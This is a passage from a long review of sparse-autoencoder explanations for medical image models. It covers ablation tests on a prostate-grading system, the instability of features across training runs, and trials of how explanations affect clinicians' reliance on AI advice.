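For each pattern, the named set reduced the calls more than any of the 20 random sets did. The named set would come first out of 21 by luck about 5% of the time, but the gaps are so wide that luck is unlikely to explain them.

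The grading networks clearly rely on the named features, especially for patterns 3 and 5. Removing these features had a much weaker effect on pattern 4, although they made up nearly the same share of the networks' input in each case: about 37% on tissue called pattern 3, 39% on pattern 4 and 41% on pattern 5. Measuring how active the features are would therefore not have revealed how much the networks rely on them.

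However, Zafeiriou and colleagues matched the random sets to the named features on how often they were active, but not on where or how strongly. An unnamed feature might be active mostly in normal tissue, so removing it could hardly affect a tumour call. The named features are only 3.4% of all features but carry 42% of the activation on tumour tissue, so removing a random set probably removed much less of that activation.

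Liu and Deng used a tighter control in two language models. They paired each feature they expected to promote a particular word with another feature of matched size that was active at the same position in the text. Removing the expected feature changed the word's score more than removing its match in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. A similar control for the prostate system would use unnamed features that are equally strong in the same tumour tissue.

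Predictions can also depend on a set of features without depending on what the set is named after. Removing the five comedonecrosis features eliminated 65% of pattern 5 calls, but this may not mean that the system relies heavily on dead tissue. On 203 tissue cores held out from training, only one of the five was associated more strongly with comedonecrosis than with the other architectures, and most of the five are also in the cords set. The cribriform set's name is more reliable, since 20 of its 24 features were most strongly associated with cribriform glands.

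### Half of the pattern 4 calls survive

When all 34 pattern 4 features are removed, the system still makes about 513 of every 1,000 pattern 4 calls. The other features are therefore enough to support roughly half of the calls, but a pathologist who saw only the maps of the named features would see none of that evidence. This omission is important because pathologists often disagree about cribriform glands, which are associated with worse outcomes.

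Zafeiriou and colleagues point out that pattern 4 is the broadest of the three. It also includes glomeruloid glands, which were too rare in the outlines to get their own feature set. The researchers conclude that part of the evidence lies in unnamed features, but the removal test can't show what that evidence is.

Some of the evidence in a model's unnamed features may duplicate the evidence in its named ones. Tian and colleagues found that well-named features can stay inactive on clear examples of their concept. When that happens, a grading network would have to learn to use other features as well. In a preliminary check on a language model, *Many Are My Names* (2026) found that removing a single feature rarely changed the behaviour it was known to be tied to. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly reports that the image regions linked to eight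 selected features mattered to an image classifier's predictions, but that the individual features were not necessarily causal on their own.

If the unnamed features duplicate the evidence for cribriform glands, the map may still highlight the right tissue. But if the networks are responding to something else, such as the stain, the map would give a pathologist the wrong reason for the grade. A developer could check whether the surviving calls fall where pathologists outlined cribriform or poorly formed glands. Pathologists could then inspect the unnamed features that most affect those calls.

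Counting calls also misses partial effects. If the threshold were 0.5 and removing the named features lowered a probability from 0.95 to 0.55, the call would stay the same, even though those features had contributed a lot to it.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) uses ablation specificity, a measure that compares the change in the intended output with the average change in all the others. The 16 features for well-formed glands would not score very well on it. Removing them nearly eliminated pattern 3 calls, but it also raised pattern 4 calls by 52% and pattern 5 calls by 19%. The networks seem to partly treat the absence of well-formed glands as evidence for a higher pattern. That is reasonable pathology, but a map of the structures present can't show it.

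### Does removal create impossible tissue?

The extra pattern 4 calls also point to a problem with the method. The slides still contained well-formed glands, but the description given to the grading networks omitted them and kept everything else. Real tissue may never produce that combination of features, in which case the networks were never trained to grade it.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that common interventions often produce embeddings unlike those that normally occur in the model. In their geometric example, natural embeddings fill a circle of radius 1, so $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ both lie on its edge. Taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives $(1, 1)$, which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle, even though each number occurs in a natural embedding.

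An intervention that produces unnatural embeddings is harmless if the unnatural part doesn't affect the rest of the model, but harmful if it activates a pathway that the model doesn't use on real inputs, because the intervention could then produce the expected result for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues stress that unnatural embeddings don't by themselves make a conclusion wrong, and that the harm depends on the researcher's claim.

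In the prostate study, the random sets help to rule out a general breakdown, but only for disturbances no larger than the ones they cause. Part of the 97.6% fall in pattern 3 calls could still be a reaction to an unusual input. A gentler test would replace the named features' strengths with values from real tissue that lacks the pattern. SCALE's redrawn slides avoid combinations that no image could produce, but they may also differ in colour or texture.

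### What the sparse features cost in accuracy

Doctors would be reluctant to accept a less accurate grade for a better explanation. To measure how much accuracy the sparse features lose, Zafeiriou and colleagues trained two grading networks with the same design, one on the sparse features and one on the original ("dense") embeddings. In the table, Dice measures how well the predicted areas overlap with the reference areas, and weighted $\kappa$ measures agreement on the slide's grade beyond chance, with larger disagreements counting more. Both equal 1 for a perfect match.

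| Test | Sparse features | Dense embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Main test slides, average Dice | 0.728 | 0.742 |
| Main test slides, $\kappa$ | 0.803 | 0.762 |
| Another hospital, pattern 3 Dice | 0.499 | 0.472 |
| Another hospital, pattern 4 Dice | 0.658 | 0.623 |
| Another hospital, pattern 5 Dice | 0.507 | 0.439 |

The sparse network was slightly worse at locating the patterns on the main test slides but better at grading whole slides. It also did better on the test set from the other hospital, but that set came from only 21 patients, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Overall, the results show little sign of a serious loss of accuracy. The five-network version used for the removal test performed about as well as the single sparse network, with an average Dice of 0.730 and a $\kappa$ of 0.784. It gave the same grade as the reference on 58% of slides and was within one grade on 88%.

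The choice of scanner mattered more. Zafeiriou and colleagues tested the system on a separate collection of 339 biopsies, each scanned on three machines. Two pathologists graded nearly all of them and agreed at a $\kappa$ of 0.811. The system's $\kappa$ with the two pathologists was 0.804 and 0.746 on Leica scans and 0.812 and 0.795 on Grundium scans, but only 0.660 and 0.634 on Hamamatsu scans.

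The named features also accounted for less of the activation on tumour tissue in the Hamamatsu scans, 31% compared with 38% for the other two scanners. But the autoencoder reconstructed these embeddings as accurately as the others, and the dense network lost accuracy too. Zafeiriou and colleagues therefore suspect that the problem arises in the embeddings, before the sparse features are computed. This is plausible, but a hospital with that scanner would still get less reliable grades. Somebody would also need to repeat the removal test on Hamamatsu slides, because the removal results above come from the main test set.

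### Explaining a device that already exists

Zafeiriou and colleagues built their grader on the sparse features. But the classifier in a tumour-grading device already on sale uses the original embedding, which an autoencoder would reproduce only in part.

For a simple classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers, we can write down what is missing. The embedding $x$ is the sum of the features' contributions and the reconstruction error $e$, so the score is

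$$w \cdot x = \sum_i c_i\,(w \cdot f_i) + w \cdot e$$

where $w$ is the list of weights, and $c_i$ and $f_i$ are the strength and direction of feature $i$. The last term is the part of the score that no feature accounts for.

In the prostate study, the error typically made up 16% to 27% of an embedding's squared length, depending on the dataset. This share doesn't measure how much of a prediction the features leave out. If an autoencoder rebuilds the embedding $(2, 1)$ as $(2, 0)$, the error is $(0, 1)$, or 20% of the squared length. A classifier that uses the first number as its score would give the same score for both embeddings. But if the score is the second number, it comes entirely from the error, so removing every feature would leave it unchanged. The developer would correctly conclude that none of the features mattered, but wouldn't know what the score depended on.

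Engels and Smith found that reconstruction error affects language models' predictions. They isolated the part of the error that they couldn't predict with a linear formula. When they replaced the model's activations with reconstructions, this part accounted for a share of the damage to predictions proportional to its size. A more careful search for the feature strengths reduced this part of the error only very slightly.

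The company could rebuild its device on sparse features, but it would then have to test the new model. That model would still be only partly transparent, like a concept bottleneck, because a pathologist couldn't see how the foundation model computed the features or how the grading networks combined them with features from neighbouring tissue.

### Features are not basic units

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether features are the basic elements of a model's reasoning by checking whether they form a complete list and whether each one is indivisible. They mainly used autoencoders for the language model GPT-2.

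To test completeness, researchers inserted features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, which means the smaller autoencoder had missed information. For example, an autoencoder with 1,536 features had a feature for the phrase "make sure" that had no close match in a version with 768 features.

Researchers tested whether features are indivisible by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into pieces for scientists, famous people, Germany and several other things. Given descriptions of such pieces, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. The breakdown was incomplete, though, since the second autoencoder explained only about 55% of the variance in the directions.

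Training an autoencoder for sparsity favours features that combine concepts. An autoencoder could describe red, green and blue circles, squares and triangles with six features, three for colour and three for shape, and each object would activate two of them. With nine features, one for each combination of colour and shape, each object would activate only one. The second description is sparser, but it has no separate features for colour and shape.

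Removing a combined feature can't show which part of it a classifier used, as with the diagonal feature in the earlier worked example. A cribriform feature might combine gland shape with the appearance of the nuclei, and the grade might depend on only one of them.

### Associations that arise by chance

Researchers who look for features linked to a diagnosis have thousands of chances to find one by accident. If none of 2,048 features had anything to do with a disease, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would flag about 100 of them. With 49,152 features, as in SAE-Rad, the same test would flag nearly 2,500.

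In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) used a statistical method called knockoffs to limit false discoveries. Enkhbayar took the 512 most active features from one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and looked for those linked to positive or negative sentiment in 4,096 sentences from film reviews.

Each feature gets an artificial copy, or knockoff, that has similar correlations with the other features but was generated without using the labels. A classifier then learns from the originals and copies together. If $\beta_j$ is the weight it gives feature $j$ and $\tilde{\beta}_j$ is the weight it gives the copy, the feature's score is

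$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

An irrelevant feature should lose to its copy about as often as it wins, so the number of large losses gives an estimate of how many large wins are false. The method chooses the lowest threshold $t$ that keeps the estimated share of false discoveries at or below 10%:

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le 0.1$$

Of the 512 features, 332 beat their copies, but only 129 (25%) beat them by enough to pass. On average, up to about 13 of those 129 would still be false discoveries. Choosing features because they seemed related to a review's sentiment could easily have produced a much longer and less reliable list.

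Enkhbayar goes further and concludes that the other 75% represent noise or spurious correlations. I think this is too strong. A relevant feature can fail a strict test, and when several features carry the same information, the classifier may give weight to only one of them. The 10% limit also assumes that feature strengths are normally distributed, which is awkward because they are often exactly zero.

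Passing the test doesn't show that the language model's predictions depend on a feature, either. The labels describe the reviews, not the model's output, so the model might not use even the 129 selected features. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the method finds associations rather than causes. The method would be most useful for narrowing a long list of candidate features before removal tests.

Zafeiriou and colleagues are less exposed to this problem because they chose the architectures in advance and checked the named features on separate tissue cores. The risk is greater in studies that search thousands of features for any that correlate with a mutation or a relapse.

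### Different training runs find different features

An autoencoder's weights start at random values set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) changed only the seed and compared the resulting autoencoders. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a counterpart in the other autoencoder with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of about 45 degrees or less).

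When an autoencoder with about 131,000 features was trained more than once on the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features were shared between runs. For a smaller autoencoder trained on Pythia 160M, 42% were shared, and even after nine runs, about 35% of features in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the others. These features tended to have less accurate descriptions, but some were easy to interpret, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Paulo and Belrose recommend viewing the features as a useful way to divide up the embedding space rather than as a list of what the model truly uses.

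Sparse autoencoders can learn different features even when their reconstruction is similarly good. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on different amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens of text. With 50 million tokens, reconstruction was very close to the reference, but only 29% of features closely matched. With 5 million tokens, 2% of features did.

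In medicine, *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) similarly found that only 21% of features recurred across three seeds in a small clinical model used to predict mortality. Overall performance seemed stable, but the features responsible for it varied between runs. The paper warns against treating individual features as robust biomarkers.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Features that almost never reappeared had little effect on predictions, and removing them did much less damage than removing a quarter as many features that nearly always reappeared. The unstable features also occupied much the same region of the embedding space in every run,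 so the autoencoders seem to divide the same information in different ways.

This helps us judge whether an autoencoder captures most of what a model uses, but it helps less with naming features, because a pathologist has to name the particular ones that one run produced. The unstable features were also active less than half as often as the stable ones, and rare features may be the important ones in medicine.

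Most of Zafeiriou and colleagues' maps were about equally accurate from run to run. They repeated the naming step seven times, four with the same autoencoder and three with newly trained ones. The map's AUROC changed by less than 0.01 for five of the six architectures. Only the AUROC for comedonecrosis varied much, from 0.719 to 0.860. A pathologist could therefore expect an equally accurate cribriform map from each run, even if different features produced it. The maps were probably this consistent because the pathologists' outlines guided each autoencoder towards the same six categories, which doesn't happen when researchers name features after training.

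But the seven runs tested the accuracy of the maps, not how much the grade depends on them. The removal percentages come from a single run, and in another run the named features might capture more or less of the evidence for pattern 4. To find out whether "about half" holds across runs, Zafeiriou and colleagues would have to train new grading networks for each run and repeat the removal test.

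## Do explanations improve clinicians' decisions?

Even after a developer has shown that a feature map marks the right tissue and that the grade depends on the mapped features, a pathologist who uses the map might make the same mistakes as before, or new ones. To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers have to compare the decisions clinicians make with and without it. Such experiments have mostly used heatmaps, and their results are mixed.

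### Trust, agreement and accuracy

An explanation could change how well doctors understand an output, how much they say they trust it, how often they agree with it, and how often their final decision is correct. Researchers often measure understanding and trust with questionnaires, but people can misjudge their own understanding. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 27 ophthalmologists often thought they understood AI outputs better than they did.

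Agreement is also hard to interpret, because it is only good when the AI is right. Accepting a wrong output is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. Suppose pathologists decide whether each of 100 biopsies contains cancer, with help from an AI that is right about 80 of them:

| | AI's answer only | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating, out of 5 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
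| Right answers accepted, of 80 | 70 | 76 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | 6 | 15 |
| All answers accepted, of 100 | 76 | 91 |
| Correct diagnoses, of 100 | 84 | 81 |

The explanation raises trust and agreement but lowers accuracy. The pathologists accept six more right answers, but also nine more wrong ones. If the AI is right in a share $p$ of cases, the change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = p\,g - (1-p)\,h$$

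where $g$ is the rise in the acceptance rate for right answers (here 7.5 percentage points) and $h$ is the rise for wrong answers (45 points). With $p = 0.8$, accuracy falls by 3 points. If the AI were right 95% of the time and the pathologists behaved the same way, accuracy would rise by almost 5 points. The break-even point is about 86%. An explanation that helps at one hospital could therefore do harm at another where the scanner makes the AI less accurate.

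In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) recommend that researchers aim for "appropriate trust", in which clinicians accept recommendations only when trust is warranted. Researchers can't measure this with a trust questionnaire unless they also know which outputs were wrong.

### When the AI is wrong

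Wrong advice can make clinicians much less accurate even without an explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

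Developers hope that explanations will help doctors catch such errors. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023 and summarised in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. About half saw only the AI's predictions, while the others also saw heatmaps on the chest X-rays.

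Both groups received some predictions from a standard model and some from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed, in percentage points:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
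| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased models. The 95% confidence interval for this benefit is −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heatmaps may have helped somewhat or not at all.

The heatmaps for the model biased by age highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density. A developer looking for shortcuts could have used this information, but it did little to help clinicians diagnose patients. A sparse feature named "low bone density" might have made the problem more obvious than a coloured patch did, but clinicians would still have had to realise that bone density was a bad reason to diagnose pneumonia.

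Explanations can also make doctors accept advice more quickly. In another randomised experiment, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice that was right six times and wrong twice. One group saw boxes around the abnormal areas, and the other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease. When the advice was right, physicians who saw boxes were correct in 92.8% of cases, and those who saw typical X-rays in 85.3%. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

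The physicians who saw boxes also spent less time on the advice and went along with it more readily, whether it was right or wrong. But they did not rate it as significantly more useful, so a questionnaire would have missed the effect. A map of cribriform glands resembles these boxes, and pathologists might accept it just as quickly. (The experiment had no group without an explanation, so it can't show whether either type is better than plain advice.)

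More detailed explanations do not necessarily improve clinicians' decisions. Ud Din and colleagues describe a breast cancer study in which 28 clinicians became less accurate as researchers added tumour locations and other details to the AI's output. In a larger experiment, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions with hand-made explanations. Neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical descriptions reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions.

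### What the reviews of 2026 found

Jackson and colleagues reviewed studies with at least 30 clinicians. Thirteen of these tested whether explanations affected performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In three of the studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept the AI's wrong recommendations.

Ud Din and colleagues reached a more favourable count from 51 studies of medical imaging, many of them much smaller. The table covers only outcomes that researchers measured directly:

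| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety, including over-reliance | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Some of the 23 positive results for decisions come from studies that compared AI plus an explanation with no AI at all, so they don't show how much the explanation itself helped. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. Most of the improvement came from the prediction, and the heatmap's contribution was not statistically significant, but Ud Din and colleagues cite the full rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive effect. When the heatmap led neurosurgeons to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

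Most of the studies are also weak. The median number of clinicians per study was 10, and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias. They judged the studies too different to combine in a meta-analysis, so there is no reliable average effect to report.

Only four of the 51 studies took place in real or nearly real clinical practice. In one, 45 emergency physicians received predictions and heatmaps while reading chest X-rays for COVID-19. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. Another study, across three centres, reported a significant improvement in diagnosis. None of the 51 studies measured whether patients were better off.

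### Explanations that seem to have helped

Explanations sometimes improve clinicians' decisions. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 79.9% with AI predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added, a statistically significant difference. However, only 34 of them improved, while 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same.

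*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed data from another experiment with dermatologists and found no improvement from adding explanations to the AI's advice. Combining independent judgements by people and the AI raised accuracy by 3 percentage points. A hospital might therefore gain more by having doctors decide before they see the AI's answer than by explaining that answer to them.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, found a larger benefit from written explanations. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups, which all diagnosed the same 20 cases. The first group had no AI. GPT-4 gave the second only a diagnosis, the third a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and the fourth a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 7.2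 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

But GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it didn't, so some of the benefit may have come from better advice. Reasoning still had an advantage when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the advice was correct. It had no significant effect when they used only cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, but they point out that this second check leaves out the cases where AI support made the most difference.

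The list of possible diagnoses did worst of the three formats, although it most resembles how doctors normally work. When both the leading diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed them in 80.0% of cases, compared with about 30% for each of the other two formats. A familiar format evidently does not guarantee good decisions, which weakens the argument that clinicians need explanations in their own terms.

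If the written reasoning does help, that fits Hatherley and colleagues' view that an explanation can be useful without matching the model's own reasoning. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for practising radiologists, warns that such text may be a plausible story made up afterwards, but a radiologist could still use it to check the diagnosis.

Of the explanations tested in these studies, concept-based ones, which use findings such as anatomical landmarks, are the most similar to sparse features. Ud Din and colleagues consider them promising but found only six studies. In one, seven radiologists scored prostate MRI scans more accurately with interactive concept explanations. But in a different study, heatmaps and similar methods did not help ten radiologists find lesions. In another, concept scores and typical examples raised six clinicians' confidence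 in wrong predictions as well as right ones.

Evidence against a diagnosis may be useful too. In a study with ten clinicians, showing arguments for and against a diagnosis improved accuracy and brought their trust more in line with whether the AI was correct. A sparse-feature display could similarly show which features raised the probability of Gleason pattern 4 and which lowered it.

### What radiologists ask for

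Studies have found that doctors want explanations. In *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), 42 of 46 participants called explainability necessary for trust, and 26 said they would analyse the explanation if a model contradicted them. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, radiologists most wanted a heatmap and a confidence level for each finding, and some also wanted to know why the AI had reached its conclusion. One said the heatmap boosted their confidence because they could see what the AI had seen. But in Jabbour and colleagues' trial, clinicians followed biased models even though they could see what the models were using.

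*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* recommends that radiologists be more sceptical. If two explanation methods disagree, radiologists should look at validation data, raise the discrepancy with the vendor and make their own judgement, rather than simply choose the explanation that fits their intuition. The review also recommends well-tested estimates of uncertainty, which could help radiologists identify cases that need a closer look.

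Radiologists can't tell from the image whether an explanation is faithful, so the developer has to supply that evidence. For example, a pathologist who knew the removal results for pattern 4 in the prostate grading system would have less reason to treat the map as a full explanation of the grade.

The most useful explanation also depends on the task. A box around an abnormality can guide a biopsy, but when a model estimates a child's bone age, there is no single abnormality to mark.

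### Has anyone tested sparse features on clinical decisions?

Searches of preprints up to November 2026 found no study in which clinicians made decisions with sparse-feature explanations. These searches did not cover medical journals, so they may have missed one. However, Ud Din and colleagues searched five databases of medical and technical literature up to November 2025, and none of the 33 explanation methods they list is a sparse autoencoder.

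In the closest study, *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on models that use intensive care records to predict outcomes such as death in hospital. Each feature covers a group of measurements over a period of time, which is easier for a clinician to interpret than a single blood pressure reading. Four clinicians rated the features as clinically plausible, with average scores of 4.07 to 4.40, but they hardly agreed on how faithful the explanations were. The study did not measure whether the explanations changed anyone's decisions.

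In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read descriptions of sparse features and predicted whether each feature would be active on a passage of text. Their averaged answers were right for 27 of 30 passages. This is a good test of the descriptions, although the researchers drew the features from the 60 with the best interpretability scores. The experts did not diagnose patients or decide whether to accept an AI recommendation, so the study does not show whether the descriptions improve clinical decisions.

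Other studies with clinicians also did not test whether explanations improve decisions. The pathologists who tested Histoscope judged whether patches belonged together, and the radiologist who reviewed Abdulaal and colleagues' reports corrected sentences. A pathologist could correctly recognise a feature for cribriform glands and then accept a wrong grade because the map looked convincing. Likewise, a doctor could overlook an omission because the report was well written.

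### A trial that would answer the question

The prostate grading system would suit such a trial, because removal tests can show which named features affect a grade. Every pathologist would see the same archived slides and the same AI grades, but researchers would randomly assign each pathologist to one of four groups:

| Group | What pathologists see with the grade | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
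| No explanation | Nothing more | Measures the effect of the grade alone |
| Heatmap | The areas that most affected the grade, without names | Shows whether marking the area is enough |
| True features | Named features that affect the grade in removal tests | Shows whether names add anything |
| Wrong features | Equally convincing features that do not affect the grade | Shows whether it matters that the explanation is true |

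The wrong features would have to be believable. A good false map would mark glands that are on the slide but whose features have no effect on the grade. One that labelled empty glass as cribriform glands would only test whether pathologists were paying attention. Each pathologist should stay in one group throughout, because anyone who noticed a false map might stop trusting the true ones.

Researchers would also have to choose features that could tell pathologists something new. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines the behavioural value of an explanation as people's average accuracy with it minus their average accuracy without it. The paper reanalyses an experiment in which people judged the sentiment of texts. The explanations contained little useful information that people didn't already have, so it is not surprising that they barely helped. Pathologists can already see cribriform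 glands, so a map of them might add little. They could learn much more from a warning that the grade depends on the stain. A pilot without explanations would show which mistakes pathologists make and what information might prevent them.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separates the effects of the AI's prediction and its explanation by revealing them in stages. In the prostate trial, pathologists could grade each slide first without AI, again after seeing the AI's grade, and a third time after seeing the explanation. The group with no explanation would also need to grade each slide a third time. Otherwise, researchers could mistake the benefit of looking again for a benefit of the explanation, a problem that also affected the Paige Prostate study.

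The main results would be the pathologists' accuracy on slides the AI graded correctly and, separately, on slides it graded wrongly. Counting rejected grades would not be enough, because a pathologist could replace one wrong grade with another. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* also recommends recording when clinicians override the AI and whether it fails more often for particular groups of patients.

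Each group in the trial would have to make nearly 400 decisions about slides that the system graded wrongly to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 50% to 60% on those slides. The prostate system matched the reference grade on 58% of its test slides, so a set of 50 would contain about 21 errors. Each group would therefore need about 19 pathologists, or rather more in practice, because decisions by the same person or about the same slide are not independent.

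If true and wrong features improved accuracy equally, the benefit would probably come from making pathologists look at the tissue again, and a simpler reminder to do so might work as well. If both made pathologists accept more wrong grades, the display would be causing over-reliance on the AI. The best result for sparse autoencoders would be if pathologists caught more of the AI's errors with true features than with wrong features, a heatmap or no explanation.

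## Has the demand for explanations changed what researchers test?

Medical papers on sparse autoencoders check the names of features more often than they check whether a prediction depends on those features. The demand for explanations could be the cause. If doctors and regulators ask for readable reasons, researchers may focus on making features readable and never find out what the model uses to make its predictions. The published papers are consistent with part of this explanation, but other causes would produce much the same pattern.

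### The drift hypothesis

The hypothesis is that demands for explanation lead researchers to select features that clinicians recognise, report how well the features' names fit, and leave out tests of what the model relies on. This can happen without anyone intending it, because each choice can be reasonable by itself even if together they move research away from verifying the model's internals.

A list of papers without removal tests would show only that such tests are rare. Showing that the demand for explanations caused this is much harder, because it requires evidence that the same researchers would have run more of these tests if nobody had asked for explanations.

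The missing test matters when a paper presents readable features as the model's reasons. A developer who offers a map of cribriform glands only to help pathologists check a slide mainly needs accurate feature names and a study with pathologists.

### How it could happen

Researchers usually train several autoencoders and keep one, so the drift could start there. Wesp and colleagues trained 32 versions for each of their image models and ranked them partly by how consistently their features matched organs. The score for a feature $f$ is

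$$M(f) = C(f)\,S(f), \qquad S(f) = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log 121}$$

$C$ is the average overlap between the sets of organs in the ten images that activate the feature most. $S$ is higher when those images show few different organs. ($H(p)$ is the entropy of the organ counts, and 121 is the number of organ labels.)

Suppose all ten images for one feature show the same four organs. Then $C$ is 1, $S$ is 0.71 and the score is 0.71. Another feature responds to streaks caused by metal, and its ten images show five jaws with dental fillings and five artificial hips. If the jaws share four labelled structures and the hips share four others, $C$ falls to 0.44, $S$ to 0.57 and the score to 0.25. The streak feature is just as consistent, and a developer looking for shortcuts would want to know about it, but it scores badly because the score is based on labelled organs, which don't include metal.

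The ranking also took into account how much of the original embedding's performance each version kept. For DINOv3, the version Wesp and colleagues selected came first out of 32 for organ consistency and eleventh for performance.

Researchers next choose which features to write about. Wesp and colleagues named the 100 with the highest scores, and *MedSAE* lists the 21 names that passed its accuracy threshold. Readers learn almost nothing about the other features. A classifier could still use any of them, because the names are not part of its input.

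Clinical labels can also hide a shortcut. *MedSAE* selected its autoencoder by how concentrated each feature's correlations were on particular medical findings. If most patients with a collapsed lung have a chest drain, a feature that responds only to drains will correlate with the label "pneumothorax" and look like a clean medical concept.

One of the 21 feature names illustrates this risk: it describes a severe pneumothorax on the right, air under the skin, and several lines or tubes. Three other names mention central lines or a cardiac device. *MedSAE* presents the 21 features as medically meaningful but doesn't test whether any of these devices affects a prediction. The naming prompt did allow for devices and image artefacts, so the researchers weren't filtering them out.

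Training can build the clinical vocabulary into the features themselves. When Zafeiriou and colleagues linked features to pathologists' outlines, they minimised

$$L = U_{\text{cores}} + U_{\text{biopsies}} + 4B + 3G$$

The two $U$ terms measure how much of the embeddings the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, $B$ is the error in predicting the pathologists' votes, and $G$ is the share of switches left open between features and tissue types. Because $B$ has a large weight, training favors features that predict the pathologists' votes, even if reconstruction gets somewhat worse.

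This worked well for naming features. The cribriform map had an AUROC of 0.899 on tissue outlined by pathologists whose work was not used in training. But a good fit no longer shows that the foundation model organised tissue this way by itself. The vocabulary also covers only labelled structures, so rare ones such as glomeruloid glands have no named features.

Finally, researchers stop once they have well-named features, because they already have a result to publish and a removal test could complicate it. Zafeiriou and colleagues found that half of the pattern 4 calls remained without the named features, which made their account less tidy.

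### Ten papers compared

The table covers ten papers, all discussed above, in which researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a medical image model and made its features a main subject. Its entries are interpretations, and it is not a survey of the field. It omits systems in which the autoencoder is one of several parts, such as Mammo-FM and SCALE, and other work such as *CXR-LanIC* (2025), on a chest X-ray classifier.

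"Tests dependence" means changing features and measuring the effect on an existing model's output. The entries on trust and regulation refer to each paper's main text. A dash marks an entry left open.

| Paper | Appeals to trust or clinical use | Cites regulation | Tests names | Tests dependence | Negative control | Reports unwanted dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdulaal and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | No | Two features, by redrawing X-rays | No | No | No |
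| Nakka, 2025 | Yes | No | Against marked regions | Yes, in groups | No | Yes, background |
| Bouzid and colleagues, 2025 | – | – | Nearly all features | Yes, by steering | – | – |
| Sun and colleagues, 2025 | – | – | Review of active features | No, retrained after removal | – | Yes, blur and borders |
| *MedSAE*, 2025 | Yes | No | By a language model | No | No | No |
| Wesp and colleagues, 2026 | Yes | No | By a language model, top 100 | No | Untrained network | No |
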